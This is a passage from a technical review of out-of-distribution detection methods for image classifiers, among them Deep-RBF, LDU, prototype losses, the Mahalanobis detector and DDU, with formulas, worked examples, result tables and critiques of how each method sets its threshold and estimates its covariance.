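Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, gave each class its own learned way of measuring distance and trained on the distances without converting them to probabilities. A matrix $A_k$ and an offset $b_k$ define the distance to class $k$:

$$d_k(x) = \lVert A_k^{\top} f(x) + b_k \rVert_p^p, \qquad L = d_y(x) + \sum_{j \ne y} \max\big(0,\ \lambda - d_j(x)\big).$$

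With $p = 1$ the distance is a sum of absolute values, and with $p = 2$ it is a sum of squares. If the correct class is at distance 2, two wrong classes are at 4 and 15, and the margin $\lambda$ is 10, the loss is $2 + 6 + 0 = 8$. Training increases the distance to the nearer wrong class until it exceeds the margin, and does not act on the other, which is already beyond it. Because the loss contains no exponential, the pull towards the correct class does not weaken when the features are far away. After training, the network rejects an input if its smallest distance exceeds a threshold $T$.

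The best version classified 99.22% of MNIST test digits correctly without rejection, compared with 99.06% for the same network with softmax. Its matrices reduced ten features to two numbers per class, so each distance ignored eight of the ten directions in feature space. An input could be arbitrarily unusual along those directions and still fall within the threshold.

Habib Zadeh and colleagues tested rejection mainly on adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause a chosen mistake. For each of 100 digits, they tried to make the networks predict each of the nine wrong classes. When both networks had trained with added noise, and the rejection threshold was strict enough to cut the RBF network's accuracy to 95%, an iterative attack succeeded for an average of 0.03 wrong classes per digit on the RBF network, compared with 1.16 on the softmax network. Without the noise, and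 with a threshold that kept accuracy at 98%, the attack succeeded for 3.93 wrong classes per digit on the RBF network and 1.03 on the softmax network, although attacking the RBF network required changing the pixels over three times as much. The protection came from the noise and the strict threshold as well as from the distances.

### Prototypes without classes

Some tasks have no classes for prototypes to represent, such as depth estimation, where a network predicts how far away each point in a photograph is. For such tasks, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) introduced LDU in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*. LDU places prototypes in a hidden layer just before the output layer. It can use any number of prototypes, and none belongs to a particular class.

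The layer computes the cosine similarity $s_i$ between the feature vector and each prototype $p_i$. This similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The layer passes $e^{-s_i}$ to the output layer, which ranges from about 0.37 for vectors that point the same way to about 2.72 for opposite ones. Franchi and colleagues chose cosine similarity because ordinary distance has no upper limit and could make training unstable.

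LDU adds three terms to the loss for the main task:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{dis}} + L_{\text{entrop}} + L_{\text{unc}}),$$

$$L_{\text{dis}} = -\sum_{i<j} \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert, \qquad L_{\text{entrop}} = \sum_i q_i \log q_i ,$$

where $q$ is the softmax of the similarities.

- $L_{\text{dis}}$ falls as the prototypes move apart, which discourages them from merging into one. Since cosine similarity depends only on direction, however, training can also lower this term by lengthening the prototypes, without changing any similarity.
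- $L_{\text{entrop}}$ is lowest when the similarities are equal. It keeps the features from relying on a single prototype.
- $L_{\text{unc}}$ trains a small extra branch, the uncertainty head, to predict the network's own task loss from the prototype layer. Franchi and colleagues rescale the losses in each batch to run from 0 to 1. Losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 2.1 become targets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and the head learns to match them through a cross-entropy loss.

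### Why LDU drops the bi-Lipschitz condition

Franchi and colleagues dropped the condition partly because, they state, spectral normalization requires a fixed input size. This is a serious restriction for semantic segmentation, where the network assigns a class to every pixel of a large image. Gradient penalties avoid that restriction but make training slow and unstable. The researchers also doubt that distances between images are worth preserving, since most points in very high-dimensional spaces are almost equally far apart.

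There is also a theoretical argument that strict limits on stretching encourage feature collapse. If a function can stretch distances by at most a factor $K$, its outputs for random inputs stay close to their average, and a smaller $K$ keeps them closer. This argument is less convincing, because halving every feature also halves $K$ but leaves the relative distances unchanged. It also concerns only the upper limit, whereas the condition's lower limit rules out collapse.

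The experiments support the practical objection for segmentation. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, a Lipschitz constraint lowered the average overlap between a softmax network's predicted regions and the true ones from 76.8% to 58.4%. On CIFAR-10, however, the same kind of constraint raised accuracy from 88.0% to 88.5% and, with house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, raised AUROC from 0.803 to 0.840.

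### LDU's results

The segmentation tests used MUAD, a set of synthetic street scenes, and BDD Anomaly, a set of real ones. Both include objects absent from the training data. The depth estimation tests used road scenes from KITTI.

| Test | Single network | Deep ensemble | LDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 88.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN, AUROC | 0.803 | 0.851 | 0.872 |
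| MUAD, overlap on normal scenes | 68.9% | 69.8% | 69.3% |
| MUAD, AUROC for unfamiliar objects | 0.862 | 0.871 | 0.882 |
| MUAD, the same in severe weather | 0.602 | 0.610 | 0.711 |
| BDD Anomaly, AUROC | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| KITTI, root-mean-square depth error | 2.798 | 2.700 | 2.757 |

LDU did best on segmentation in severe weather, where its AUROC was about 0.10 higher than the ensemble's. It took 14 milliseconds to segment an image, the same as a single network, while the ensemble took 56.

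The baselines that LDU beat on CIFAR-10 may have been poorly trained. The plain softmax ResNet-18 in the original DUQ experiment was about six points more accurate than LDU and had a higher AUROC (0.906) for detecting the same house-number images. Franchi and colleagues also write that detection improves with more prototypes, but LDU's AUROC fell from 0.848 with 16 prototypes to 0.813 with 32, then rose to 0.863 with 64 and 0.872 with 128.

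In their supplement, Franchi and colleagues removed the extra losses one at a time. The uncertainty head alone gave an AUROC of 0.820. Adding the entropy term raised it to 0.836, adding the term that separates the prototypes raised it to 0.861, and adding both raised it to 0.872. The AUROC ranged from 0.834 to 0.872 depending on the weight $\lambda$, so some settings were better than softmax but worse than the ensemble.

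For depth estimation, Franchi and colleagues measured how well the uncertainty ranks pixels by their error, where 0 is perfect. LDU's best setting scored 0.08, as did the ensemble and a simpler single network trained to output a variance with each depth.

### Where unfamiliar inputs land

Like DUQ's classification loss, the losses of all three methods contain terms only for training images and prototypes, so none of them prevents feature collapse by itself. The position of an unfamiliar image in feature space is a by-product of what the network learned from familiar ones. The image may be far from every prototype, as nearly all the photographs were in the test by Yang and colleagues, but training does not ensure this.

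Habib Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that inputs the network should reject may fall in accepted regions, though they consider this uncommon. If examples of such inputs are available, they suggest adding $\sum_j \max(0, \lambda - d_j(x))$ to the loss for each one to push it away from every class. They note that unfamiliar inputs are too varied for any training set to cover, which limits this remedy.

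Franchi and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they cannot guarantee separate features for familiar and OOD inputs. Their evidence that LDU reduces collapse comes from two small networks trained on the two-moons data, both about 99% accurate. In a two-dimensional projection of the features, the two classes overlapped in the ordinary network but were separate in the network with prototypes. Both classes were familiar, so this result doesn't show that LDU better separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

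### Distance and predicted error

A distance score and LDU's uncertainty head also measure different things. The distance depends on where an input's features lie, not on how often the network makes mistakes there. The head learns from the network's losses on training images, which are high where classes overlap. It should therefore predict a high error for a scrawl between a 3 and an 8, even if the training set contains many similar scrawls. But it has not been trained on anything like an image of a shoe.

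On the two-moons dataset, Franchi and colleagues found that after normal training, the uncertainty head assigned high uncertainty to the strip between the crescents, which they interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. They then made artificial outliers by adding noise to the data and retrained only the head on them. The head then assigned high uncertainty to the area surrounding the data, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should. They did not see this problem in their vision experiments and did not use outliers there. A predicted loss still combines both kinds of uncertainty unless the training target excludes the unavoidable error caused by noise.

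They also found that the largest value in the prototype layer indicated epistemic uncertainty well without the head. They chose the head because they had trained it for this purpose. But its good results on unfamiliar objects do not show that predicting error can reliably replace measuring distance.

### Recent comparisons with softmax

*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared the loss of Yang and colleagues with ordinary softmax training. They trained ResNet-18 five times on each data set and followed a standard benchmark that separates near-OOD images from far-OOD images, which are less similar to the training data. The table gives the average AUROC.

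| Trained on | Softmax, near | Prototypes, near | Softmax, far | Prototypes, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.809 | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.835 | 0.808 | 0.912 | 0.897 |

The prototypes gave no consistent gain, and on ImageNet-200 they were clearly worse. But Genç and colleagues scored the prototype networks by probabilities computed from the distances, which discards information about how far an input is from all the classes. They also chose the weight of the prototype loss by classification accuracy, which led to small values of 0.01 and 0.001. Their results are evidence against using prototype training to improve probabilities, but they don't show how well the raw distance would have worked.

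Other recent methods change the number of prototypes. Yang and colleagues had found that using two to five per class did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10, but some classes are more varied than others. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) adds prototypes during training where the existing ones are overloaded and removes those that lie ambiguously between classes.

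In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) choose the number of prototypes for each class before training. They first examined an earlier method, PALM, which gives every class six prototypes. On CIFAR-100, 55 of PALM's 600 prototypes nearly coincided with one from another class, such as leopard and tiger or rose and tulip. Their method, APEX, groups the images of each class using features from a separate pretrained network, then sets the number of prototypes based on how many groups the data support. This eliminated all the near-overlaps between prototypes of different classes.

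With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, APEX had an average AUROC of 0.929 on five far-OOD sets, compared with 0.746 for the highest softmax probability. On near-OOD images, APEX had 0.810 and softmax 0.723. These are large gains, but PALM had already achieved most of them, with 0.925 on far-OOD and 0.798 on near-OOD images. The adaptive numbers contributed little to far-OOD detection. When Peng and colleagues shuffled them among the classes at random, the AUROC before the final scoring step fell from 0.926 to 0.924, less than the variation between runs.

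Like DUQ, APEX updates its prototypes as moving averages, so its lead over softmax is not evidence for learning them by gradient descent. Peng and colleagues base the final score on the Mahalanobis distance from each class's average features, not from its prototype. This distance takes into account how much the features vary in each direction. They use the prototypes only to adjust the score slightly, and without that adjustment the AUROC falls from 0.929 to 0.926. The prototypes help mainly by shaping the features during training, and a Gaussian model fitted to those features then rejects unfamiliar inputs.

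## Fitting Gaussian densities after training

An engineer can fit a Gaussian model to the features of an ordinary trained softmax classifier by running the training images through it once and computing the average and spread of each class's feature vectors. The network's weights don't change, so its accuracy stays the same, and there is no second loss term to balance against the first. DUQ, by comparison, lost about a percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its loss failed to converge with a hundred classes.

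### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that works with any trained softmax classifier. They compute the mean feature vector of each class and a single covariance matrix that all the classes share:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^{\top},$$

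where $N_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$ and $N$ is the total. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each feature varies around its class mean and which features vary together. The confidence score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ puts deviations into units of standard deviation. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A deviation of 2 in the more variable feature adds 4 to the squared distance, while a deviation of 0.5 in the less variable one adds 25. The deviation of 2 would add more under ordinary distance. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and used Tiny-ImageNet photographs as OOD inputs. Mahalanobis distance detected them better than either ordinary distance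 to the class means or the highest softmax probability.

Their reason for choosing Gaussians is a link to softmax. If each class has a Gaussian distribution with the shared covariance, and class $c$ has frequency $\pi_c$, then

$$\log\big[\pi_c\, p(f \mid c)\big] = \mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1} f \;-\; \tfrac12 \mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c \;+\; \log \pi_c \;-\; \tfrac12 f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1} f \;+\; \text{constant}.$$

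The term $-\tfrac12 f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1} f$ and the constant are the same for every class, so they cancel when Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities. The remaining score for each class is a weight vector times the features plus an offset, as in a softmax output layer.

The cancelled term makes the density decrease with distance from the data. For example, suppose a single feature has a standard deviation of 1 in each of two equally common classes, with means of −1 and 1. An input with a feature value of 10 gets a probability of almost exactly 1 for the class centred at 1, although it lies nine standard deviations from that class's mean. Under the Gaussian model, its squared distance from that mean is 81.

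A softmax classifier can be accurate even when its features aren't Gaussian. Lee and colleagues claim only that the features "might" be Gaussian. To test this, they assigned each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance and got about the same accuracy as softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This is good evidence that the means and the shared covariance capture the boundaries between classes, but weaker evidence about the regions far from every mean, where OOD detection takes place.

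### Three additions

The Mahalanobis score alone improved moderately on softmax. The table gives results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data. The last column is the share of SVHN images that each detector rejects when its threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. ODIN is an earlier method that alters the input and rescales the output of a softmax classifier.

| Score | AUROC | House numbers rejected |
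|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.899 | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis alone | 0.939 | 54.5% |
| Mahalanobis with input perturbation | 0.983 | 92.3% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 0.984 | 91.5% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 0.991 | 96.4% |

The plain score missed 45.5% of the house numbers and did worse than ODIN. With both additions, it missed only 3.6%.

Input perturbation shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the confidence score:

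$$\hat x = x + \varepsilon\, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x M(x)\big).$$

The detector then scores $\hat x$ instead of $x$. This also raises confidence for unfamiliar images, so it helps only when confidence rises more for familiar ones.

Lee and colleagues combine layers by computing class means and a shared covariance at several depths of the network, then taking a weighted sum of the layers' scores, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$. They found that early layers often detected OOD images better than the last one, for example with Tiny-ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. This would be expected if later layers discard information that doesn't help distinguish the classes.

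The third addition is tuning on OOD data. Lee and colleagues set the layer weights by logistic regression on validation samples. According to *Igeood* (2022), a later paper on OOD detection, these samples mix familiar and OOD examples, so the user needs unfamiliar examples in advance, much as van Amersfoort and colleagues needed NotMNIST to tune DUQ on clothing. Lee and colleagues report that they could also tune their method on training samples alone without losing performance, so this requirement may be avoidable.

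The additions also make the method slower than a single forward pass. Perturbing an image requires a gradient with respect to its pixels and then another forward pass, and the full method computes a separate perturbation for each layer.

Fitting the densities after training also makes it possible to add classes without retraining the network. To add an eleventh class to a ten-class classifier, Lee and colleagues compute the new class's mean and covariance, then set the shared covariance to 10/11 of the old matrix plus 1/11 of the new class's covariance. They report better results than with a retrained softmax classifier.

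### DDU's changes to the network

Mukhoti and colleagues suspect that Lee and colleagues needed their three additions because their method did not constrain the features, which left its score vulnerable to feature collapse. DDU drops the additions and regularizes the features instead.

The network is a residual network with spectral normalization, trained with the ordinary softmax loss. Mukhoti and colleagues also make two small changes to the architecture so that the features respond to more of the input:

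- Where a residual network halves the resolution of an image, the shortcut around the block usually keeps only the top-left pixel of each two-by-two patch. DDU averages the four pixels, so a change in any of them can pass through.
- The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces every negative number with 0, so −1 and −5 become indistinguishable. DDU multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, which turns them into −0.01 and −0.05.

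DDU therefore leaves training almost unchanged. An engineer can add the detector of Lee and colleagues to a network that is already trained, but DDU as published requires a new training run. DDU also doesn't guarantee that features won't collapse. The proof that residual blocks preserve distances requires a limit on stretching below 1, but Mukhoti and colleagues used cross-validation to set the limit to 3 in an experiment with handwritten digits.

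### Fitting and scoring

After training, DDU makes one pass through the training set. Write $z = f(x)$ for the feature vector, which DDU takes from the last convolutional layer. For each class it computes a mean, a covariance matrix and a frequency:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma_c = \frac{1}{N_c-1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^{\top}, \qquad \pi_c = \frac{N_c}{N}.$$

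Unlike the detector of Lee and colleagues, DDU gives each class its own covariance matrix, which requires enough training images in every class for the matrix to have an inverse. This procedure is Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA). The feature density is the weighted sum of the class densities:

$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal N(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c).$$

A low value of $\log q(z)$ indicates high epistemic uncertainty. The fit has no settings to tune, whereas DUQ needs a length scale, a penalty weight and an averaging rate for its centroids. DDU's only extra setting is the limit used in spectral normalization.

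### What the determinant changes

For a feature vector of $n$ entries, the log-density of one class is

$$\log \mathcal N(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c) = -\tfrac12\Big[\underbrace{(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c)}_{\text{squared Mahalanobis distance}} + \log\det\Sigma_c + n\log 2\pi\Big].$$

The determinant $\det \Sigma_c$ measures the volume over which the class spreads. If all classes share a covariance matrix, this term is the same for each of them and cannot change the order of the scores. With separate matrices it can, as an example with two features shows:

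| Class | Standard deviation in each direction | Squared Mahalanobis distance | $\log\det\Sigma_c$ | Log-density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.5 | 4 | −2.77 | −2.45 |
| Wide | 2 | 1 | 2.77 | −3.72 |

The input is closer to the wide class in Mahalanobis distance, but it has a higher density under the narrow class because the wide class spreads its probability over 16 times the area.

The gap in log-density between classes with different spreads grows with the number of features. Suppose one class has a 10% larger standard deviation than another in each of 512 directions. At equal Mahalanobis distances, its log-density is lower by $512 \times \ln 1.1 \approx 49$. If the features are Gaussian, the log-density of images within one class has a standard deviation of only about 16. Most images from the more varied class would therefore score below a typical image from the other class, even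 though both classes were in the training data. A single density threshold would then reject more images from the more varied class. A threshold on Mahalanobis distance would treat the two classes alike.

Class frequency matters much less. A class that is ten times rarer loses only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$.

### The threshold

DDU should flag an input as OOD when its density is low:

$$\log q(z) < \tau .$$

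The pseudo-code in the DDU preprint reverses this comparison. It stores the log-density in a variable named "epistemic_uncertainty" and flags the input when that variable is at or above the threshold. A programmer who copied it would accept the house numbers and reject the ordinary photographs. The preprint's prose and formal algorithm give the comparison correctly.

Mukhoti and colleagues set $\tau$ from the training data, so DDU doesn't need OOD examples. They describe the rule as flagging densities below the "99% quantile", which would literally flag 99% of the training images. They presumably mean the density that 99% of training images exceed, so the rule would flag 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The false alarm rate on new photographs may be higher than 1%, because both the network and the Gaussians were fitted to the training images.

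If the density is above the threshold, DDU uses the softmax layer for the prediction and the softmax entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty. If the density is below it, the user should trust neither the prediction nor the entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues keep the softmax layer because the mixture of Gaussians that best describes the features will not generally give well-calibrated class probabilities. Temperature scaling, which divides all the softmax layer's scores by one constant, can also recalibrate the layer without affecting the density.

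### Results on small photographs

The main experiment used a Wide-ResNet-28-10 and averaged results over 25 training runs. The ensemble has five networks, and its uncertainty score is predictive entropy. SNGP replaces the softmax layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

| Trained on | OOD images | Softmax | SNGP | Ensemble | DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.940 | 0.977 | 0.979 |
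| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.911 | 0.921 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.774 | 0.857 | 0.795 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.789 | 0.830 | 0.831 |

These are the best results for leaving the training loss unchanged. Mukhoti and colleagues' method, DDU, improved on softmax in every row, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 96.0% and expected calibration error at 0.85%. DDU also worked with a hundred classes. It again beat the other single-network methods on CIFAR-10-C, which adds blur, noise and other corruptions to CIFAR-10 photographs.

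DDU and the ensemble are more evenly matched. When they were trained on CIFAR-10, their scores for detecting house numbers as OOD images differed by less than the reported variation between runs. The ensemble led by 0.008 on CIFAR-100 images, and DDU led by 0.010 on Tiny-ImageNet. Both gaps are well beyond that variation, but DDU's lead shrinks to 0.002 if the ensemble is scored by mutual information. When they were trained on CIFAR-100, DDU led by 0.080 on house numbers, its only large lead, and by 0.002 on Tiny-ImageNet. The ensemble was also the more accurate classifier, at 96.6% on CIFAR-10 and 82.8% on CIFAR-100, where DDU reached 81.0%.

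Some of these margins depend on the network. With a ResNet-50, also over 25 runs, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers was 0.938 for softmax and 0.948 for both DDU and the ensemble. DDU's lead over softmax was 0.010, compared with 0.034 for the Wide-ResNet. When the ResNet-50 was trained on CIFAR-100, DDU scored 0.873 against house numbers, almost the same as with the Wide-ResNet, but softmax rose from 0.774 to 0.813. Part of DDU's large lead with the Wide-ResNet therefore came from an unusually weak baseline.

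Mukhoti and colleagues also tested the energy score, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the output layer's scores. It too works with an unmodified classifier and behaves like an unnormalized density. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers it reached 0.946, hardly better than softmax entropy, which suggests that the feature vector contains information about familiarity that the output layer loses. The comparison is confounded, though, because the energy score came from networks without spectral normalization.

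It is harder to say how much regularization contributed. Mukhoti and colleagues cite an earlier density method that did not constrain the features and separated CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.74. They name feature collapse as one possible cause. But the plain Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues reached 0.939 on the same pair, also without constraints, so collapse is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With its additions, that detector reached 0.991, higher than DDU, though on a different network. Mukhoti and colleagues also acknowledge that residual connections may contribute to DDU's performance even without spectral normalization.

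### ImageNet-O

DDU did less well on ImageNet-O, where softmax entropy did little better than guessing. The preprint and the CVPR 2023 version give different numbers for this test. The ensemble here has three networks and uses mutual information.

| Network | Version | Softmax | Ensemble | DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | preprint | 0.507 | 0.555 | 0.594 |
| ResNet-50 | conference | 0.514 | 0.624 | 0.713 |
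| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | preprint | 0.504 | 0.580 | 0.632 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | conference | 0.527 | 0.648 | 0.731 |

Both versions list the same accuracy and calibration error for these networks, so the classifiers were probably the same. The difference probably arose when Mukhoti and colleagues computed or evaluated the uncertainty scores. DDU ranks first in both versions, so its lead over the ensemble is more reliable than its absolute score. Even at 0.731, DDU would give the familiar image the higher uncertainty score in about 27% of pairs.

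### Cost

Fitting the densities takes little compute. Mukhoti and colleagues trained their softmax baselines on CIFAR for 350 passes through the data, and one more pass without weight updates would add well under 1% to the training compute. Spectral normalization adds some work to each training step, but less than DUQ's gradient penalty.

The covariance matrices take up as much memory as DUQ's weight matrices of the same size. Scoring an image takes roughly one multiplication per covariance entry, so the computation is negligible for CIFAR-10 but grows in proportion to the number of classes.

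Mukhoti and colleagues measured prediction time for semantic segmentation on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. They treated each pixel's features as a separate data point. One Gaussian per class was enough for all positions in the image, because pixels of the same class had similar features wherever they were.

| Method | Time per image | Overlap with the true regions |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 275 ms | 78.5% |
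| DDU | 264 ms | 78.5% |
| Ensemble of three | 876 ms | 78.5% |
| MC dropout, five passes | 1,577 ms | 78.6% |

MC dropout runs one network repeatedly while switching off random units. DDU can't be faster than the network it runs on, so the 11-millisecond gap must come from the implementation or the measurement. The density added no noticeable delay.

### Independent tests

*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) repeats a demonstration from the DDU paper, with clean and ambiguous handwritten digits as the familiar data and FashionMNIST clothing as the OOD data. The feature density of a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization again separated clothing from digits, but a density fitted to an intermediate layer did so equally well without spectral normalization. This result supports fitting a density after training more strongly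 than it supports DDU's explanation of why that works. The test is also easier than separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, because clothing looks very little like digits.

Researchers have also included DDU in comparisons outside image recognition. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) treats DDU as a modification of the Mahalanobis method. The paper summarizes earlier work as showing that density methods detect OOD inputs well but help only in some cases when a model must decide which predictions to withhold.

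*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) considers DDU and DUQ for brain-computer interfaces that classify the brain signals of people imagining movement. It objects that density methods assume a particular distribution, which may be wrong, whereas distance methods do not. The objection applies to DDU because softmax training does not force a class's features to follow a Gaussian distribution. If a class forms two separate clusters, such as dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, a single Gaussian puts its highest density between them, where there may be no training images.

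Distance methods have this problem too. DUQ's centroid would lie between the two clusters, unless training had pulled them together. When all classes share a covariance, the Mahalanobis distance of Lee and colleagues ranks inputs in the same order as the log-density of the nearest class, so using it instead of the density doesn't help. A more direct remedy is to drop the Gaussian shape. The study of medical texts includes one method that does this, nonparametric uncertainty quantification, which uses a kernel density estimator. This estimator places a small bump of probability around each training example and adds the bumps up. It can therefore represent two clusters, but it has to compare each new input with stored examples instead of with one mean per class.

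## How covariance, normalization and layer choice change the score

An image's Mahalanobis score is computed from a trained network's features, but it also depends on choices made after training, such as the covariance matrix, the feature scale and the layer. If those choices decide whether the score succeeds, better ones should turn a poor detector into a good one without changing the network's weights. Researchers can test this by comparing scores computed with different choices on the same trained network.

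### When a class covariance has no inverse

The squared Mahalanobis distance from a mean $\mu$ is a sum with one term for each of $D$ directions in feature space:

$$(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{\ell_d^2}{\lambda_d}.$$

The directions are the principal components of the features, which are perpendicular and uncorrelated. $\lambda_d$ is the variance along direction $d$, and $\ell_d$ is how far the input lies from the mean along that direction. If the variance along any direction is zero, the formula divides by zero.

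A covariance matrix estimated from two examples has variance in only one direction, along the line that joins them. In general, $n$ examples give at most $n-1$ such directions, because their deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the last deviation follows from the others. The number of directions is the rank of the matrix. If the rank is lower than the number of features, the matrix is singular, meaning it has no inverse.

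| Network and training data | Features | Images per class | Highest possible rank | Directions left without variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 640 | 5,000 | 640 | none |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 640 | 500 | 499 | at least 141 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,048 | about 1,300 | about 1,299 | at least 749 or so |

DDU fits a separate covariance matrix to each class, so its published results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with these networks must have relied on some correction to those matrices.

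### What each repair assumes

Lee and colleagues' detector uses one covariance matrix for all classes. On CIFAR-100, the matrix is estimated from all 50,000 training images, so it can reach rank 640. Sharing the matrix assumes that every class spreads in the same directions and by the same amounts. Suppose two equally common classes have variances of 1 and 4 along some direction, so the shared variance is 2.5. An image three standard deviations from the mean of the narrow class then gets a squared distance of 3.6 instead of 9 and appears typical. An equally unusual image from the wide class gets 14.4 instead of 9.

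Shrinkage keeps a separate matrix for each class but mixes it with a more stable target $T$:

$$\tilde\Sigma_c = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_c + \alpha\, T .$$

If $T$ is the shared covariance and $\alpha = 0.1$, a direction in which the class's examples don't vary gets a tenth of the shared variance in that direction. This assumes $T$ is roughly right wherever the class has too few examples to estimate its own variance.

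Adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, giving $\Sigma_c + \varepsilon I$, makes the matrix invertible by increasing the variance in every direction by $\varepsilon$. The choice of $\varepsilon$ determines how much the score depends on directions in which the training features have no variance. A deviation of 0.01 along one of these directions adds 1 to the squared distance if $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, and 100 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.000001. A tiny $\varepsilon$ chosen only to make the computation run can therefore cause these directions to dominate the score.

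### Errors in a covariance that does have an inverse

A covariance fitted to one class can be inaccurate even when the class has more examples than features. Suppose the 640 features of one CIFAR-10 class are exactly Gaussian. Over the 5,000 images used for the fit, the average squared distance is almost exactly 640. Over new images from the same class it is about 734, because the fit underestimates the variance in some directions and the distance divides by that variance. A threshold that accepts 99% of the training images would reject well over half of the new ones. With a shared covariance fitted to all 50,000 images, the average for new images is about 648, and a threshold set the same way rejects only about 2%.

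*Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* demonstrates this effect with simulated data, where the fitted Gaussians lie far from test samples drawn from the same distribution. It also finds that estimation error can hide near-OOD inputs. The method can detect outliers only beyond a certain distance from the known data, which depends on the number of features and shrinks as the training set grows. One modification the paper examines is a single covariance matrix for all classes.

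AUROC doesn't reveal the threshold problem because it compares OOD images with new familiar images, whose distances have already increased. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still raise far too many false alarms if its threshold is set on training data.

### A two-class example

Even a perfectly estimated covariance does not determine which feature directions should affect the score. Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, with means at $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$. Both classes have a variance of 1 in the first feature and 0.01 in the second. Only the first feature distinguishes the classes.

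The point $(2, 0.5)$ matches the second class in the first feature but is five standard deviations away in the second, so its squared distance is $0.5^2/0.01 = 25$. The point $(4.5, 0)$ lies beyond both classes along the feature that distinguishes them, but its squared distance is $2.5^2/1 = 6.25$. The Mahalanobis score therefore ranks $(2, 0.5)$ as more unusual.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) proposed a correction in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels, and subtract its squared distance $D_0^2$ from the squared distance $D_c^2$ to each class. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

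$$\text{RMD}(z) = \min_c D_c^2(z) - D_0^2(z).$$

In the example, the overall Gaussian has its mean at the origin. Its variance is $1 + 4 = 5$ in the first feature, because it includes the gap between the classes, and still 0.01 in the second.

| Point | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to overall Gaussian | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 25 | 25.8 | −0.8 |
| (4.5, 0) | 6.25 | 4.05 | 2.2 |
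| (2, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The subtraction reverses the order. It also gives $(2, 0.5)$ the same score as the mean of the second class, because the second feature adds 25 to both distances and cancels. Relative distance therefore cannot detect unusual values in features that have the same distribution in every class. Whether the subtraction helps depends on which features distinguish OOD inputs from familiar ones.

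### Where unfamiliar images deviate

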